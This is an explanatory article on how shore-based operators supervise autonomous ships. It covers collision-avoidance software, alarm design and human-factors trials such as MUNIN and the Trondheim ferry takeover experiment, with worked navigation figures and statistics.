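# Supervising autonomous ships from a remote operation centre

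## What a remote operation centre is, and what its operators supervise

A remote operation centre is a place away from a ship where people monitor the ship and, when necessary, control it. These ships, officially called maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) but usually known as autonomous ships, can operate to some degree without human action. For example, one may be steering north with nobody on its bridge while another vessel approaches from the right. Software on board has detected the other vessel, calculated that the two will pass too close, and selected a turn to starboard (right). Ashore, a remote operator sees both vessels on a screen and has about 15 minutes to decide whether that turn is correct. If it is, the operator lets the ship carry on. If the turn is wrong, or the software has misjudged the other vessel's course, the operator must take control and steer the ship from the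 desk.

Officers on a ship's bridge face much the same traffic, but they look out of the window and act on their own judgement. The operator ashore has to check a choice that software has already made, without seeing the view, hearing the engine or feeling the deck move. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, writes that decisions in uncrewed operations have to come "from integrated data rather than direct observation". Haagensen, an executive at Ocean Infinity, which runs uncrewed vessels, calls this more demanding than the traditional way of working.

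### Inside a centre

A remote operation centre is any location remote from a ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code in effect since July 2026. The code belongs to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. Under the British definitions in the *RO Glossary*, the centre can be mobile, or aboard another vessel that has a crew. Older texts call it a "shore control centre".

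Each operator sits at a control station with computers, communication terminals and the controls for one or more ships. The screens typically show an electronic chart display (ECDIS), the standard digital sea chart on a ship's bridge, along with radar, camera pictures and the condition of the machinery. A communication link, often by satellite, carries the ship's sensor data ashore and the operator's commands back. The operator can see only as much as the link's capacity allows, and commands take effect only after a transmission delay.

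The operator's job at that station depends on whether the ship steers itself. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), a survey of a hundred studies, separates remote control from remote supervision. In remote control, the operator steers the ship in real time, as an officer on the bridge would. In remote supervision, the ship steers itself and the operator monitors it, stepping in only when necessary.

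Supervision can be more or less active. Zhang and colleagues describe a backup operator, who keeps evaluating the incoming information and decides whether to take over, and an operator on standby, who waits until the system requests help. The change of control is called a takeover if the operator detects the problem and takes control, and a handover if the system detects it and passes control to the operator. The difference matters for safety because a handover can only deal with problems the system can detect. If the software misses a small fishing boat, it won't request help, and an operator on standby will have no reason to check.

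IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sets out four degrees of autonomy, which for some years were the usual way to sort autonomous ships. At degree one, the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board operate it or stand ready to take control. At degree two, people control the ship from another location, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, people control it from another location with no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself.

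IMO drew up the degrees to review its existing treaties, a task it finished for the safety treaties in 2021, and they fit real operations only loosely. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, notes in *Autonomous ships* that the degrees do not form a hierarchy and that a ship can operate at more than one during a voyage. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, wants the industry to drop them, because on a single ship one function may be autonomous, another remotely operated, and another may still need people on board. The 2026 code treats functions separately for the same reason. The degrees also have no clear place for an operator who watches a self-steering ship and can overrule it, since degree three describes a ship that people control from elsewhere and degree four a ship that decides for itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that even at degree four, people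 ashore still monitor the ship and remain the backup when automation fails.

### Centres at work in 2026

Large cargo ships are still a long way from crossing oceans without a crew. According to Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, the commercial market today is in smaller uncrewed craft, on and under the surface, that survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor offshore wind farms. Reiner cites a count of 825 designs and prototypes on offer worldwide, including underwater drones. The count does not measure how many vessels are under supervision on a given day.

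The OMS Group opened a remote operation centre in Singapore in September 2026. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) reports that the centre supervises long-range uncrewed vessels that survey routes for undersea cables. Certified master mariners, who are qualified to captain a ship, pilot the vessels from the same room as survey specialists, who check the data as it comes in. The company stresses that professionals watch the vessels continuously.

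The Norwegian company Reach Subsea operates Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that inspects gas infrastructure in the North Sea between Britain and Norway. The vocabulary for such vessels is loose. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous", while Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* presents it as an example of remote operation, a step short of ships independent enough for one crew to oversee several. Krogness also reports on the electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. In July 2026, while awaiting final approval, it still carried two people who could take control if necessary.

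At Ocean Infinity, Haagensen's company, a small team ashore oversees several vessels at once on coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Much of the company's other shore work has little to do with navigation. For ships that still have a reduced crew, staff ashore control survey instruments or watch for marine mammals. So the staff of a remote operation centre may or may not be responsible for avoiding collisions.

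Companies want each operator to supervise more vessels, since much of the saving comes from this. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes a shift from one operator controlling one vessel to operators who oversee several and mainly intervene, though they must be able to take over any of them at any time. Krogness describes how the SEAMLESS research project would make this workable. In normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information for each ship. When a ship has trouble, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew ashore takes over some of them.

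Ramidi, in *The MASS Code*, doubts that staffing for the average day is safe. Bad weather, heavy traffic and technical failures can affect several ships at once, so a ratio of ships to operators that looked efficient in the morning may be dangerous by the afternoon. Calling in another crew partly answers this objection by adding operators, but they have not been following the ship and must learn its situation when there is least time to do so. Company and trade press accounts explain what the centres are for, but they are much weaker evidence of how well supervision works when something goes wrong, which is why experiments and accident investigations matter.

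### A crossing encounter in numbers

In the situation from the opening paragraph, suppose the ship under supervision, called own ship, steers north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour; a nautical mile is 1,852 metres). The other vessel is 4 nautical miles to the north-east (bearing 045°) and steers west at 10 knots.

Navigators measure the danger with two quantities. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if both hold their course and speed, and TCPA is the time until that happens. Let **r** be the position of the other vessel relative to own ship and **v** its velocity relative to own ship. After a time t the distance between them is |**r** + **v**t|. Setting the derivative of its square to zero gives the moment when the distance is smallest:

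TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** · TCPA|

With the eastward component written first, **r** is (2.83, 2.83) miles. The other vessel's velocity is (−10, 0) knots and own ship's is (0, 12), so **v** is (−10, −12). The dot product **r**·**v** is −62.2 and |**v**|² is 244. TCPA is therefore 0.255 hours, or about 15 minutes, and CPA is about 0.36 miles, or 670 metres.

Without a computer, a navigator would notice the danger from the bearing. After five minutes the distance has dropped from 4 miles to 2.7, but the bearing has changed by less than three degrees. A nearly steady bearing to an approaching vessel is the classic sign of a risk of collision.

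The COLREGs, the 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea, determine which vessel has to act. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way and should, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of it. Here, own ship must give way. The other vessel is meant to hold its course and speed at first, so that own ship can predict where it will be. If own ship does nothing, after 14 minutes it will cross a little under half a mile ahead of the other vessel's bow, which it should avoid under the rule.

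These are the outcomes of some possible actions, assuming for simplicity that own ship changes course or speed instantly and the other vessel continues as before.

| Own ship's action | TCPA (minutes) | CPA (nautical miles) | Which vessel passes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 15 | 0.36 | Own ship |
| Turns 10° to starboard | 14 | 0.04 | The other, barely |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 12 | 0.83 | The other |
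| Slows to 6 knots | 20 | 0.97 | The other |
| Turns 30° to port | 20 | 1.62 | Own ship |

The worst choice is a small turn of 10 degrees in the right direction. Own ship is on course to pass ahead of the other ship, and to pass astern instead it has to turn through the heading that leads to a collision. A 10-degree turn puts it almost exactly on that heading. An operator who looked only at the closest point of approach (CPA) would approve the turn to port, because it produces the largest distance in the table, but that turn still takes own ship across the other ship's bow.

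### How a collision-avoidance system works

The collision-avoidance system is the software that deals with such an encounter. It works in four stages: sensing what is around the ship, assessing the risk, choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out.

An autonomous ship uses several kinds of sensor because each has gaps. Zhang and colleagues list day and night cameras, laser scanners (lidar), microphones and weather instruments, alongside data such as the identity and position that ships broadcast by radio. Sensor fusion combines these streams into one picture, in which an echo and a shape in a camera image become a single vessel with a position, a course and a speed. Small errors in this picture carry through to every later step. If the other vessel in the crossing encounter were making 12 knots instead of 10, the two ships would collide, but a system that measured that vessel's speed as 10 knots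 would still report a CPA of 0.36 miles.

In the risk assessment, the software predicts where each vessel is heading, calculates the CPA and TCPA, and determines which of the COLREGs applies. The simplest prediction is that the other vessel will go straight on, but this fails when the vessel turns.

For the choice of manoeuvre, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, give a formal description. The system generates a set of possible paths T for own ship and gives each path τ a cost φ in the situation S. The cost is the sum of separate components f, each of which stands for an objective that a person can understand:

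φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

The system then selects the path with the lowest total:

τ\* = argmin φ(S, τ), over all τ in T

The planner that Jose and colleagues use has seven components. They include the risk of collision with moving obstacles, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the course and speed of a moment earlier. The last of these discourages switching back and forth between two plans. In the crossing encounter, holding course loses no time but scores badly on collision risk and rule compliance. A 30-degree turn to port scores well on collision risk but badly on rule compliance. A 30-degree turn to starboard scores somewhat poorly on departure from the route but well on the rest, and with sensible weights it should beat both.

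How a system manoeuvres depends heavily on those weights, which engineers set in advance and the operator normally never sees. Two systems with different weights may turn the same way in one encounter and opposite ways in the next. The easy cases an operator has watched a system get right are therefore a weaker guide than they seem to what it will do in a hard one.

The autopilot carries out the plan in stages. The planner in Jose and colleagues' study follows the chosen path for five seconds, then repeats the whole calculation with fresh data. This lets the ship respond if the other vessel turns, but a plan the operator has just judged acceptable can change a few seconds later.

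Jose and colleagues expect collision avoidance to need human supervision for the foreseeable future. In the arrangement they study, the system alerts the operator when a risky situation begins and proposes a path. The operator either approves the path or rejects it by taking control of the vessel.

### What the operator needs to know

To choose well between those two, the operator needs situation awareness. The standard definition, quoted in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), comes from a 1988 paper by Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist. Its three levels are perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the crossing encounter, an operator at the first level has noticed a vessel 4 miles to the north-east steering west. At the second level, the operator understands that the two courses cross and that own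 ship must give way. At the third, the operator foresees that the ships will pass 0.36 miles apart in a quarter of an hour unless someone acts.

A supervisor needs to understand the software as well as the traffic, at the same three levels: whether it has detected the other vessel, whether it has classed the encounter as a crossing in which own ship gives way, and what it will do and when. A navigator who knows everything about the traffic but nothing about the software cannot tell whether to intervene, because the software may be about to make the same turn the navigator has in mind.

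Endsley distinguishes two ways to supply that knowledge, transparency and explanation. Transparency shows the operator what the system perceives, has decided and plans to do, and on what basis. For the crossing encounter, a transparent chart display would mark the other vessel as detected, give the CPA and TCPA, label own ship as the give-way vessel and draw the planned turn. Designers often divide this information into transparency layers, each showing one stage of the system's processing. An explanation tells the operator why the system chose an action, in terms of the system's objectives. For example, it turns 30 degrees to starboard because that keeps the vessels 0.83 miles apart and avoids crossing ahead.

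In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley says transparency concerns the present and near future, while explanation mainly concerns the past. An explanation improves operators' mental model, their general idea of how the system works, which helps them in later encounters. The National Academies committee similarly thinks that people under time pressure decide from what the display shows at that moment, and that extensive explanations belong in calmer periods, before a decision or after the event.

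Jose and colleagues also use the distinction, but base it on content: transparency covers what the system perceives and does, and explanation covers the objectives behind it. They produce their explanations before the manoeuvre by simulating the next stretch of the voyage. This conflicts with Endsley less than it may appear to, because the National Academies committee accepts that explanations can help with a decision when there is enough time to take them in. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much time is available. Fifteen minutes is probably enough to read a sentence or two of reasons in open water with one other vessel, but it may not be in a harbour with five vessels moving.

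The evidence for transparency is firmer than the evidence on when to explain, though most of it comes from outside shipping. The National Academies cite a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, who found that transparency helps against the effects of being out of the loop, when an operator has stopped following events closely enough to intervene well. Ramidi explains that a person supervising a reliable system has little to do for long periods and gradually loses awareness, but must act fast on the rare occasions when the system fails. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because failures are less frequent.

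Operators also need calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. They have to judge each manoeuvre in the traffic at the time, so a general opinion of the software, good or bad, is not enough. In the crossing encounter, the operator should accept a turn of 30 degrees to starboard and stop one that ends at 10 degrees, but the two look much alike on the chart for the first minute or so.

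## The MUNIN trials: five seafarers in a simulated shore control centre

From 2012 to 2015, seven European partners worked on how a cargo ship might cross an ocean with nobody on board. Their project, MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), had a budget of 3.8 million euros, partly funded by the European Commission. Porathe (2014), in *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, describes the planned ship, a 200-metre bulk carrier of 57,000 tonnes deadweight that existed only in a simulator. According to MUNIN's *Final Report Summary*, the ship would steer itself only on the deep-sea part of its voyage, and a team would board and take over near the coast.

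People ashore would still have to watch the ship, so the partners built a prototype remote operation centre, which they called a shore control centre, and asked seafarers to work in it. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes two days of trials with five participants. Four were master mariners with between 2.4 and 8.6 years as deck officers, and the fifth was a ship's engineer. None had supervised several ships at once before.

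### Six ships on one desk

The designers wanted each operator to watch six ships. The workstation had a dashboard for every ship, plus an electronic sea chart, a weather chart and a conning display, which summarises a ship's movement and steering. Each dashboard had nine panels, such as "Sailing" and "Security", which the operator could open to see more detail. MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015), in *Final Report*, count 145 items of information per ship, which the designers chose with the help of six nautical officers. For six ships, that makes 54 panels and 870 items.

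Nobody can read 870 items continuously, so each panel carried a coloured flag. Green meant everything was within its limits. If a value crossed a preset threshold and the ship's own controller could not correct it, the flag turned yellow or red. Yellow meant the operator had to pay attention but might not need to act, while red meant a critical situation that required immediate action. The operator was therefore on standby and depended on the software to detect trouble.

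Rings beside the dashboard showed who or what was controlling the ship. In autonomous mode, the ship followed a planned track and speed but could change course by itself to avoid a collision or bad weather. In remote control, the centre had full command of the ship's movements. The ship also had a fallback mode called fail-to-safe and a manual mode for when people on board were steering.

The operator worked with three other people. A supervisor shared out the work and called in help, an engineer advised on machinery, and a captain made the final decisions. The project assumed that the captain was also legally responsible for the ships. The operator could change a ship's course and speed from the desk. For precise manoeuvres, the operator was expected to join the captain in a separate "situation handling room", where they steered with a joystick on a projected chart.

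### Five scenarios in two days

The participants had about two hours to learn all this, including an hour of practice. The first two scenarios were engine faults (a failed injection pump and an overflow of water), and both began with a yellow flag. In the third, another ship failed to give way as the COLREGs required, and the operator got a red flag. In the fourth, heavy weather raised a yellow flag, then a red one after the software meant to find a better route failed. In the last, the captain had to take the ship through a channel to an anchorage and hand it over to a team coming aboard.

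The mariners swapped roles between scenarios, with one acting as operator and another as captain. A project member played the supervisor to keep events close to the script. Participants said aloud what they were thinking, and the researchers filmed them and interviewed them after each scenario. The results therefore mostly describe what people did and said. Man and colleagues do not report reaction times or compare scores.

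### Ship sense and harmony

Man and colleagues use two ideas from earlier research on ship handling to explain what changes when a navigator moves ashore. Ship sense is the skill of using everything the navigator sees, hears and feels to judge how a ship is behaving and what it will do next. The navigator uses this skill to achieve harmony, which means that the ship's movement suits the wind, the water and the traffic around it. Harmony depends on the surroundings, the ship's inertia and instruments, and the navigator's spatial awareness, knowledge and experience.

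On a bridge, navigators combine their knowledge and experience with what they sense directly of the ship and its surroundings. An officer feels the ship start to roll, looks at the waves and eases the speed, perhaps without consulting an instrument. Ashore, navigators still have their knowledge and experience, but they perceive the ship and its surroundings only through sensors and screens.

| Cue | What it gives an officer on board | What the operator had in the trial |
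|---|---|---|
| Motion | Rolling, pitching and slamming show how the ship is coping with the sea | A still room, a weather chart and status flags |
| Sound | A change in engine noise can come before any alarm | No sound from the ship |
| View outside | Traffic, waves and open water in one look | Separate screens to search and match up |
| Inertia | A feel for how slowly the ship answers the helm | Figures, and a predicted track in the handling room |
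| Urgency | Grows as the officer watches events develop | A flag that changes colour |

The middle column comes from research on ship handling and from mariners' knowledge of their work. Nobody ran the same scenarios on a ship's bridge, so the trial can show what information operators lacked but not how much this worsened their performance.

The participants valued motion and sound mainly as a way to check instrument readings. One wanted cameras and microphones on the ship because "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines". An officer on the bridge who sees a strange engine reading can listen to the engine. The operator ashore could only compare one screen with another, and both might depend on the same faulty sensor.

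Losing the view outside also changes the operator's work. Man and colleagues expect scanning screens and combining what they show to become one of the main tasks. In the crossing encounter with the vessel 4 miles to the north-east, an officer at the window would see the vessel's position, its heading and the open water to starboard all at once, but the operator has to piece these together from a chart symbol, some figures and the correct ship's dashboard.

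The designers tried to replace the feel of inertia with software in the handling room that simulated the ship's movement faster than real time, to show the operator where a given rudder or engine order would take the ship. The project's hypothesis was that this would allow safe and exact manoeuvring from ashore, even with a two-second delay. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the hypothesis failed the test. They blame the software's limited functions and the operators' lack of time to learn how the ship handled. The second reason suggests that a predicted track is most useful to someone who already knows the ship, but a remote operator may be responsible for several ships that handle differently.

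### Where the operators lost track

Man and colleagues group the problems into five gaps, which concern the loss of ship sense, detecting trouble, passive monitoring, the operators' understanding of the new system, and the chain of command.

Sometimes no alarm appeared when one should have, and sometimes operators almost overlooked an alarm that did appear. One operator, busy with several tasks, missed an alarm altogether. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". This is a fault of the prototype more than of remote operation, since adding a sound is easy.

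The passive monitoring is harder to correct. An officer on watch follows a situation as it develops, but the operators in the trial mostly started following it when a flag changed colour. The flag showed that a value had crossed a limit, but not how quickly it was changing or how long they had to act. Some operators sensed that a yellow flag would turn red, while others felt that events overtook them, and one said the system "creates panic".

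Using thresholds designed for the bridge can make this worse. Suppose that in the crossing encounter a red flag appears once the CPA is below half a mile and less than six minutes remain. By then an officer on the bridge could have been watching the other vessel for nine minutes and may have decided what to do. An operator who was busy with another ship only then starts to assess the situation, with the vessel 1.6 miles away. Finding the right dashboard, checking the chart, calling the supervisor and briefing the captain might take four minutes, leaving two minutes to turn a 200-metre ship.

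Man and colleagues therefore want alarms ashore to come earlier than on board and to show the trend as well as the current state. In the example, such an alarm would show at 4 miles that the vessels were going to pass too close and that 15 minutes remained. They also propose using sound and vibration to draw the operator's attention.

The system's complexity and software faults weakened the operators' mental model of it. Switching between ships added another kind of error. Man's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology*, returns to the trial and notes that an operator could mistake the ship on the screen for another. The operator could then apply a correct decision to the wrong vessel.

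The last gap was organisational. When an engine failed, the operator soon realised that the problem was beyond a navigator's competence and asked for the engineer. In the collision scenario, the operator was a trained navigator who was expected to solve the problem alone, and later admitted, "I called the captain late". There was no rule for when to call. The captain had not been following the ship, and had to learn the situation from the operator and the shared displays before making the final decision. Man and colleagues call the captain the weakest link in the team because the captain had the most authority but the least situation awareness. They ask whether captain and operator should be separate roles at all.

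### How much five people and a prototype can support

A trial of this size is good at finding common faults. If a design flaw affects 30 per cent of operators, the chance that it will affect at least one of five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. That applies to flaws all five are exposed to, such as silent alarms. Only one operator faced the collision scenario, so the chance of seeing such a flaw there is only 30 per cent. The late call to the captain also comes from one person in one encounter. It shows that an experienced navigator can wait too long when there is no rule for when to ask for help, but it is not enough to estimate how often navigators would.

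The trial also cannot separate the effects of being ashore from those of partly unfinished software and only two hours of training for a new job. Better alarms and more practice might remove much of the confusion, but operators ashore would still lack the motion of the ship and the view from its bridge. The evidence that they lack these cues is therefore stronger than the evidence about the effects of lacking them.

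MacKinnon and colleagues judged the results more favourably. One of their hypotheses was that an operator would have time to grasp the situation and make an evasive manoeuvre when another ship was 4 miles away. They rated it "not declined", meaning that the tests did not refute it, and gave the same verdict for engine faults and for transferring control to and from a team on board. These verdicts are hard to reconcile with participants' complaints that alarms left them too little time. They are also weak evidence, because a few scenarios, questionnaires and interviews can easily fail to refute a false hypothesis. In a later session, they examined whether one operator could manage six ships when two events coincided, and called the result inconclusive. MUNIN therefore did not establish whether one person can safely supervise six ships.

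### What an operator ashore may gain

A ship's officer stands watch at night, far from home, on a moving ship, with only the colleagues on board. MacKinnon and colleagues imagine a chain of centres around the world that pass a ship from one to the next, so that the people in control always work in daylight. They also suggest that pilots could set up a centre specialising in one difficult stretch of water, so that a ship would have local experts for that stretch and others for the next.

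An operator ashore can also have help closer at hand. In the engine scenarios, the operator could get a licensed engineer through the supervisor, and one engineer ashore could serve several ships. Operators ashore generally see and hear less than officers on board, but not always. The MUNIN ship was to carry infrared as well as daylight cameras, and at night the infrared cameras could show an operator a small boat that an officer at the window would miss.

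The trial did not test any of these gains, and each would need arrangements that carry their own risks. A chain of daylight centres, for example, would probably reduce fatigue, but it would need a change of operator several times a day. Each new operator would have to learn the traffic and the state of the ship, and the captain in the trial was weakest at such moments.

### Copying the bridge, or replacing it

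Man argues in the thesis that the MUNIN participants' familiarity with charts and conning displays is not a sufficient reason to put the same instruments ashore, though it is a good one. Man calls reusing them this way "old wine in a new bottle". The instruments were designed to support an officer on a bridge, who can also look out of the window and feel the ship, but an operator ashore has to rely on them alone.

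The main evidence is a follow-up by Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*. They built a remote supervision prototype on top of a complete ship's bridge system. Six men each went through four scenarios of 20 to 30 minutes, avoiding collisions while supervising six simulated ships. A researcher set off the alarms by hand at planned moments, so the study did not test whether software would have detected the danger in time.

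The instruments were mature and reliable, yet many of the earlier problems recurred. Participants made decisions slowly, relied too much on the automation and lacked ship sense. Some became so absorbed in one alarm that they missed the next. Participants responded differently to the same unidentified object, partly because they had no rules for uncrewed ships to follow.

There were no collisions, though Man compares the safety of the outcome to rolling dice. The small number of runs, 24 from six people and four scenarios, also calls for caution. Even if the runs had been independent, which they were not, seeing no collisions in 24 would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 12 per cent per run.

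*Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the same study that unadapted bridge tools reduced situation awareness. This slightly overstates the evidence, because all six participants used the same kind of set-up, with no adapted tools for comparison. The study does show that reliable equipment is not enough. Saghafian and colleagues found only eight empirical papers that met the criteria for their review of the field, so a study of six people is still an important part of the evidence.

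Another experiment in Man's thesis suggests that navigators strongly prefer a view to a screen. Eight river pilots in a ship simulator had a tablet that recommended speeds for passing under bridges in Gothenburg. As they came close to a bridge, most ignored the tablet, looked out of the window and adjusted the ship by eye. The view from that window was simulated, so a wide artificial view may partly replace a real one, at least for pilots who already know the river.

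The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has gone furthest in this direction. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes NTNU's Prometheus workstation, which began as a single screen in a van. After seven rounds of design, it became a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound, and controls that give feedback through touch. Its designers want the operator to feel present on the vessel. They tested it with a small autonomous ferry, milliAmpere1, and reported better situation awareness and lower mental load. The cluster, which promotes the Norwegian industry, does not say how many operators took part or how large the improvement was. It is also unclear which feature helped, since the workstation combined the panorama, sound and touch feedback.

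Prometheus's designers are trying to supply the cues that a row of bridge instruments leaves out, though the result might look like the copied bridge that Man warns against. It is harder to say whether a feeling of presence suits supervision. It makes sense for an operator steering one vessel, but someone watching six cannot feel present on all of them, and hearing six engines at once would be useless.

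Yang (2026), in *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, takes the opposite approach for ferries in Gothenburg. One screen shows the whole fleet and which vessel needs attention first. A second shows the selected problem, the system's recommendation and the possible responses. The operator can stop a ferry, hold it in place, call for help or approve a recommendation, but cannot steer. Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype and found its logic understandable, which is encouraging, but their review did not test safety. The design also does not specify what happens when stopping is not enough. A centre that supervises several ships and sometimes has to steer one may need both an overview and a cockpit, and a quick way to switch between them.

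### The same problems on electric ferries

By 2026 researchers could visit working centres as well as build prototypes. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, gathered interviews and observations from 44 maritime professionals on Nordic ferries, in remote operation centres and at related sites. Seventeen of them were engineers or technical experts, while MUNIN had only one participant from that group. Much of what they said concerned future operations, so the study is better evidence of what experienced people expect to go wrong than of how often problems occur.

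The engineers also mentioned losing smell as a cue. On board, they smell burning insulation or hear an unfamiliar noise from a machine before any value crosses an alarm threshold. A camera cannot replace that, and a sensor can do so only if its designers anticipated the fault. The navigators missed informal contact with nearby vessels and being able to judge angles by eye.

These ferries also complicate MUNIN's advice on alarms. On one, the engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds at once. If alarms ashore simply came earlier, as Man and colleagues recommended in 2015, operators would get more warnings about situations that resolve themselves, and monitoring six ships would multiply those warnings. People who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding to them. The display could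 give early notice by showing a trend silently, with an alarm sounding only if the trend continues. Man and Persson recommend combining related alarms and ranking them by importance, which would help in a blackout, when hundreds of alarms have one cause.

More screens have not solved the problem either. One centre had up to 13 screens at each workstation, showing systems that worked in different ways. Man and Persson saw a connection fail during one of their visits. Specialists in remote pilotage told them that a delay of more than about a second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres, and the delay in the MUNIN manoeuvring test was about two seconds.

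The chain of command is also unsettled. Some navigators thought people on board should keep authority over manoeuvres for now, while an engineer at a remote operation centre wanted the centre in charge from the start. One company planned to leave authority with its captains at first and gradually give the centre more responsibility, but it had barely defined how control would pass between them at each stage. Participants feared that in an emergency the crew and the centre's staff might both hesitate or give conflicting orders.

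## Taking control at short notice: the Trondheim ferry experiment

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tried to measure what makes remote operators more likely to act too late. They asked 32 people in Trondheim, Norway, to supervise simulated passenger ferries that sometimes needed rescuing. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, describe the set-up in detail and use data from the experiment to estimate how likely an operator is to fail.

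### Two boats in a canal

The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre vessel that NTNU built to cross a canal about 100 metres wide. It steered itself back and forth at 3 knots while 7-metre boats passed along the canal at about 5 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass.

In the dangerous event, the ferry stopped for one boat and was left in the path of a second, because its software could deal with only one boat at a time. The operator had to notice the second boat, press a button for manual control and move the ferry away with a joystick. Otherwise, the second boat hit the ferry at full speed.

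Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds, counted from the moment the second boat became a danger. At 5 knots, a boat covers 51 metres in 20 seconds and 154 metres in 60. The operator in the earlier crossing encounter had 15 minutes, so these results apply most directly to small craft in confined water. They also don't account for the person steering the other boat, who in a real canal would probably try to avoid a stationary ferry.

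### Five factors, 32 combinations

Veitch and colleagues varied five factors, each with two levels. Participants were navigators or gamers. They watched the ferries for 5 or 30 minutes before anything went wrong, supervised one ferry or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and worked with or without a decision support system.

Five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. This is called a factorial design. Its advantage is that every comparison uses all the participants. To study the effect of time, the researchers compare the 16 people who had 20 seconds with the 16 who had 60. Both groups contain equal numbers of navigators and gamers, and of people with one ferry and with three. The other factors are balanced in the same way, so these differences should cancel out. The weakness is that each combination of the five factors was tested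 on only one person.

The 16 navigators held Norwegian licences and worked on coastal ferries, and 11 had the highest class of certificate, which covers ships of any size. The 16 gamers regularly played computer or console games. Five of the 32 participants were women.

Cheng and colleagues scored each takeover on timeliness and quality. It was timely if the participant switched to manual control before the time ran out. Its quality was adequate if both boats were more than about 15 metres away at that moment, the combined length of the ferry and a boat. They also measured how close the boats came while the participant was steering, and asked in interviews whether the participant had noticed the danger in advance and had a plan. From these results they built a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions to outcomes through probabilities, which here are the shares of participants who succeeded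 or failed under each condition.

### Who took control in time

Cheng and colleagues report the share of timely takeovers for each combination of time, number of ferries and "warning", which seems to be their term for the decision support. Each combination had four people, so the shares give the counts below. The intervals are rough calculations from those counts. The p-value is the probability of a difference in takeover times at least this large if the factor had no effect.

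| Factor | Late takeovers, easier condition | Late takeovers, harder condition | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 0 of 16 (60 seconds) | 6 of 16 (20 seconds) | 38 (10 to 61) | below 0.0001 |
| Number of ferries | 1 of 16 (one) | 5 of 16 (three) | 25 (−3 to 50) | 0.035 |
| Warning | 1 of 16 (on) | 5 of 16 (off) | 25 (−3 to 50) | 0.007 |
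| Monitoring time | – | – | – | 0.16 |
| Navigator or gamer | – | – | – | 0.99 |

Time mattered most, as all six late takeovers happened to people who had only 20 seconds. All four people who had 20 seconds, three ferries and no warning took over too late. Either giving people a warning or giving them only one ferry to watch reduced this to one out of four. These groups are small, so the results could owe a lot to chance. Four failures in four attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 40 per cent.

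The p-values for the number of ferries and the warning differ even though the counts are identical, so they probably come from takeover times in seconds. If so, the tiny p-value for available time is hard to interpret, because someone with a minute to spare may take longer. The counts are better evidence that 20 seconds was too short for some people.

Cheng and colleagues write that ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, but the proportions they report imply only six, and they do not explain the difference. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data openly, so readers can check the count.

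With 60 seconds, all 16 participants took control in time, though the true rate of late takeovers could still be as high as about 17 per cent. Taking control in time did not guarantee a good position. In the model, the chance of a takeover that was both timely and far enough from the boats was 69 per cent with 60 seconds and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. The second figure is probably too low because it was calculated by multiplying the share who were in time (10 of 16) by the share who were far enough away (5 of 16), as if the two were unrelated. People who took control while both boats were still at a distance were presumably also in time, which would make the share 5 of 16, or 31 per cent. With that figure, tripling the time still roughly doubled the chance of a good takeover.

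Three participants collided after they had taken control and started steering. In the model, the manoeuvre had a 12 per cent chance of being adequate, 75 per cent of being inadequate and 13 per cent of failing. An adequate performance meant having a plan and keeping both boats more than 15 metres away throughout. This strict standard may have been difficult even for a skilled operator to meet, because the ferry had stopped to let the first boat pass. The chance of failure is therefore more informative than the chance of an adequate performance.

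### What a warning is worth

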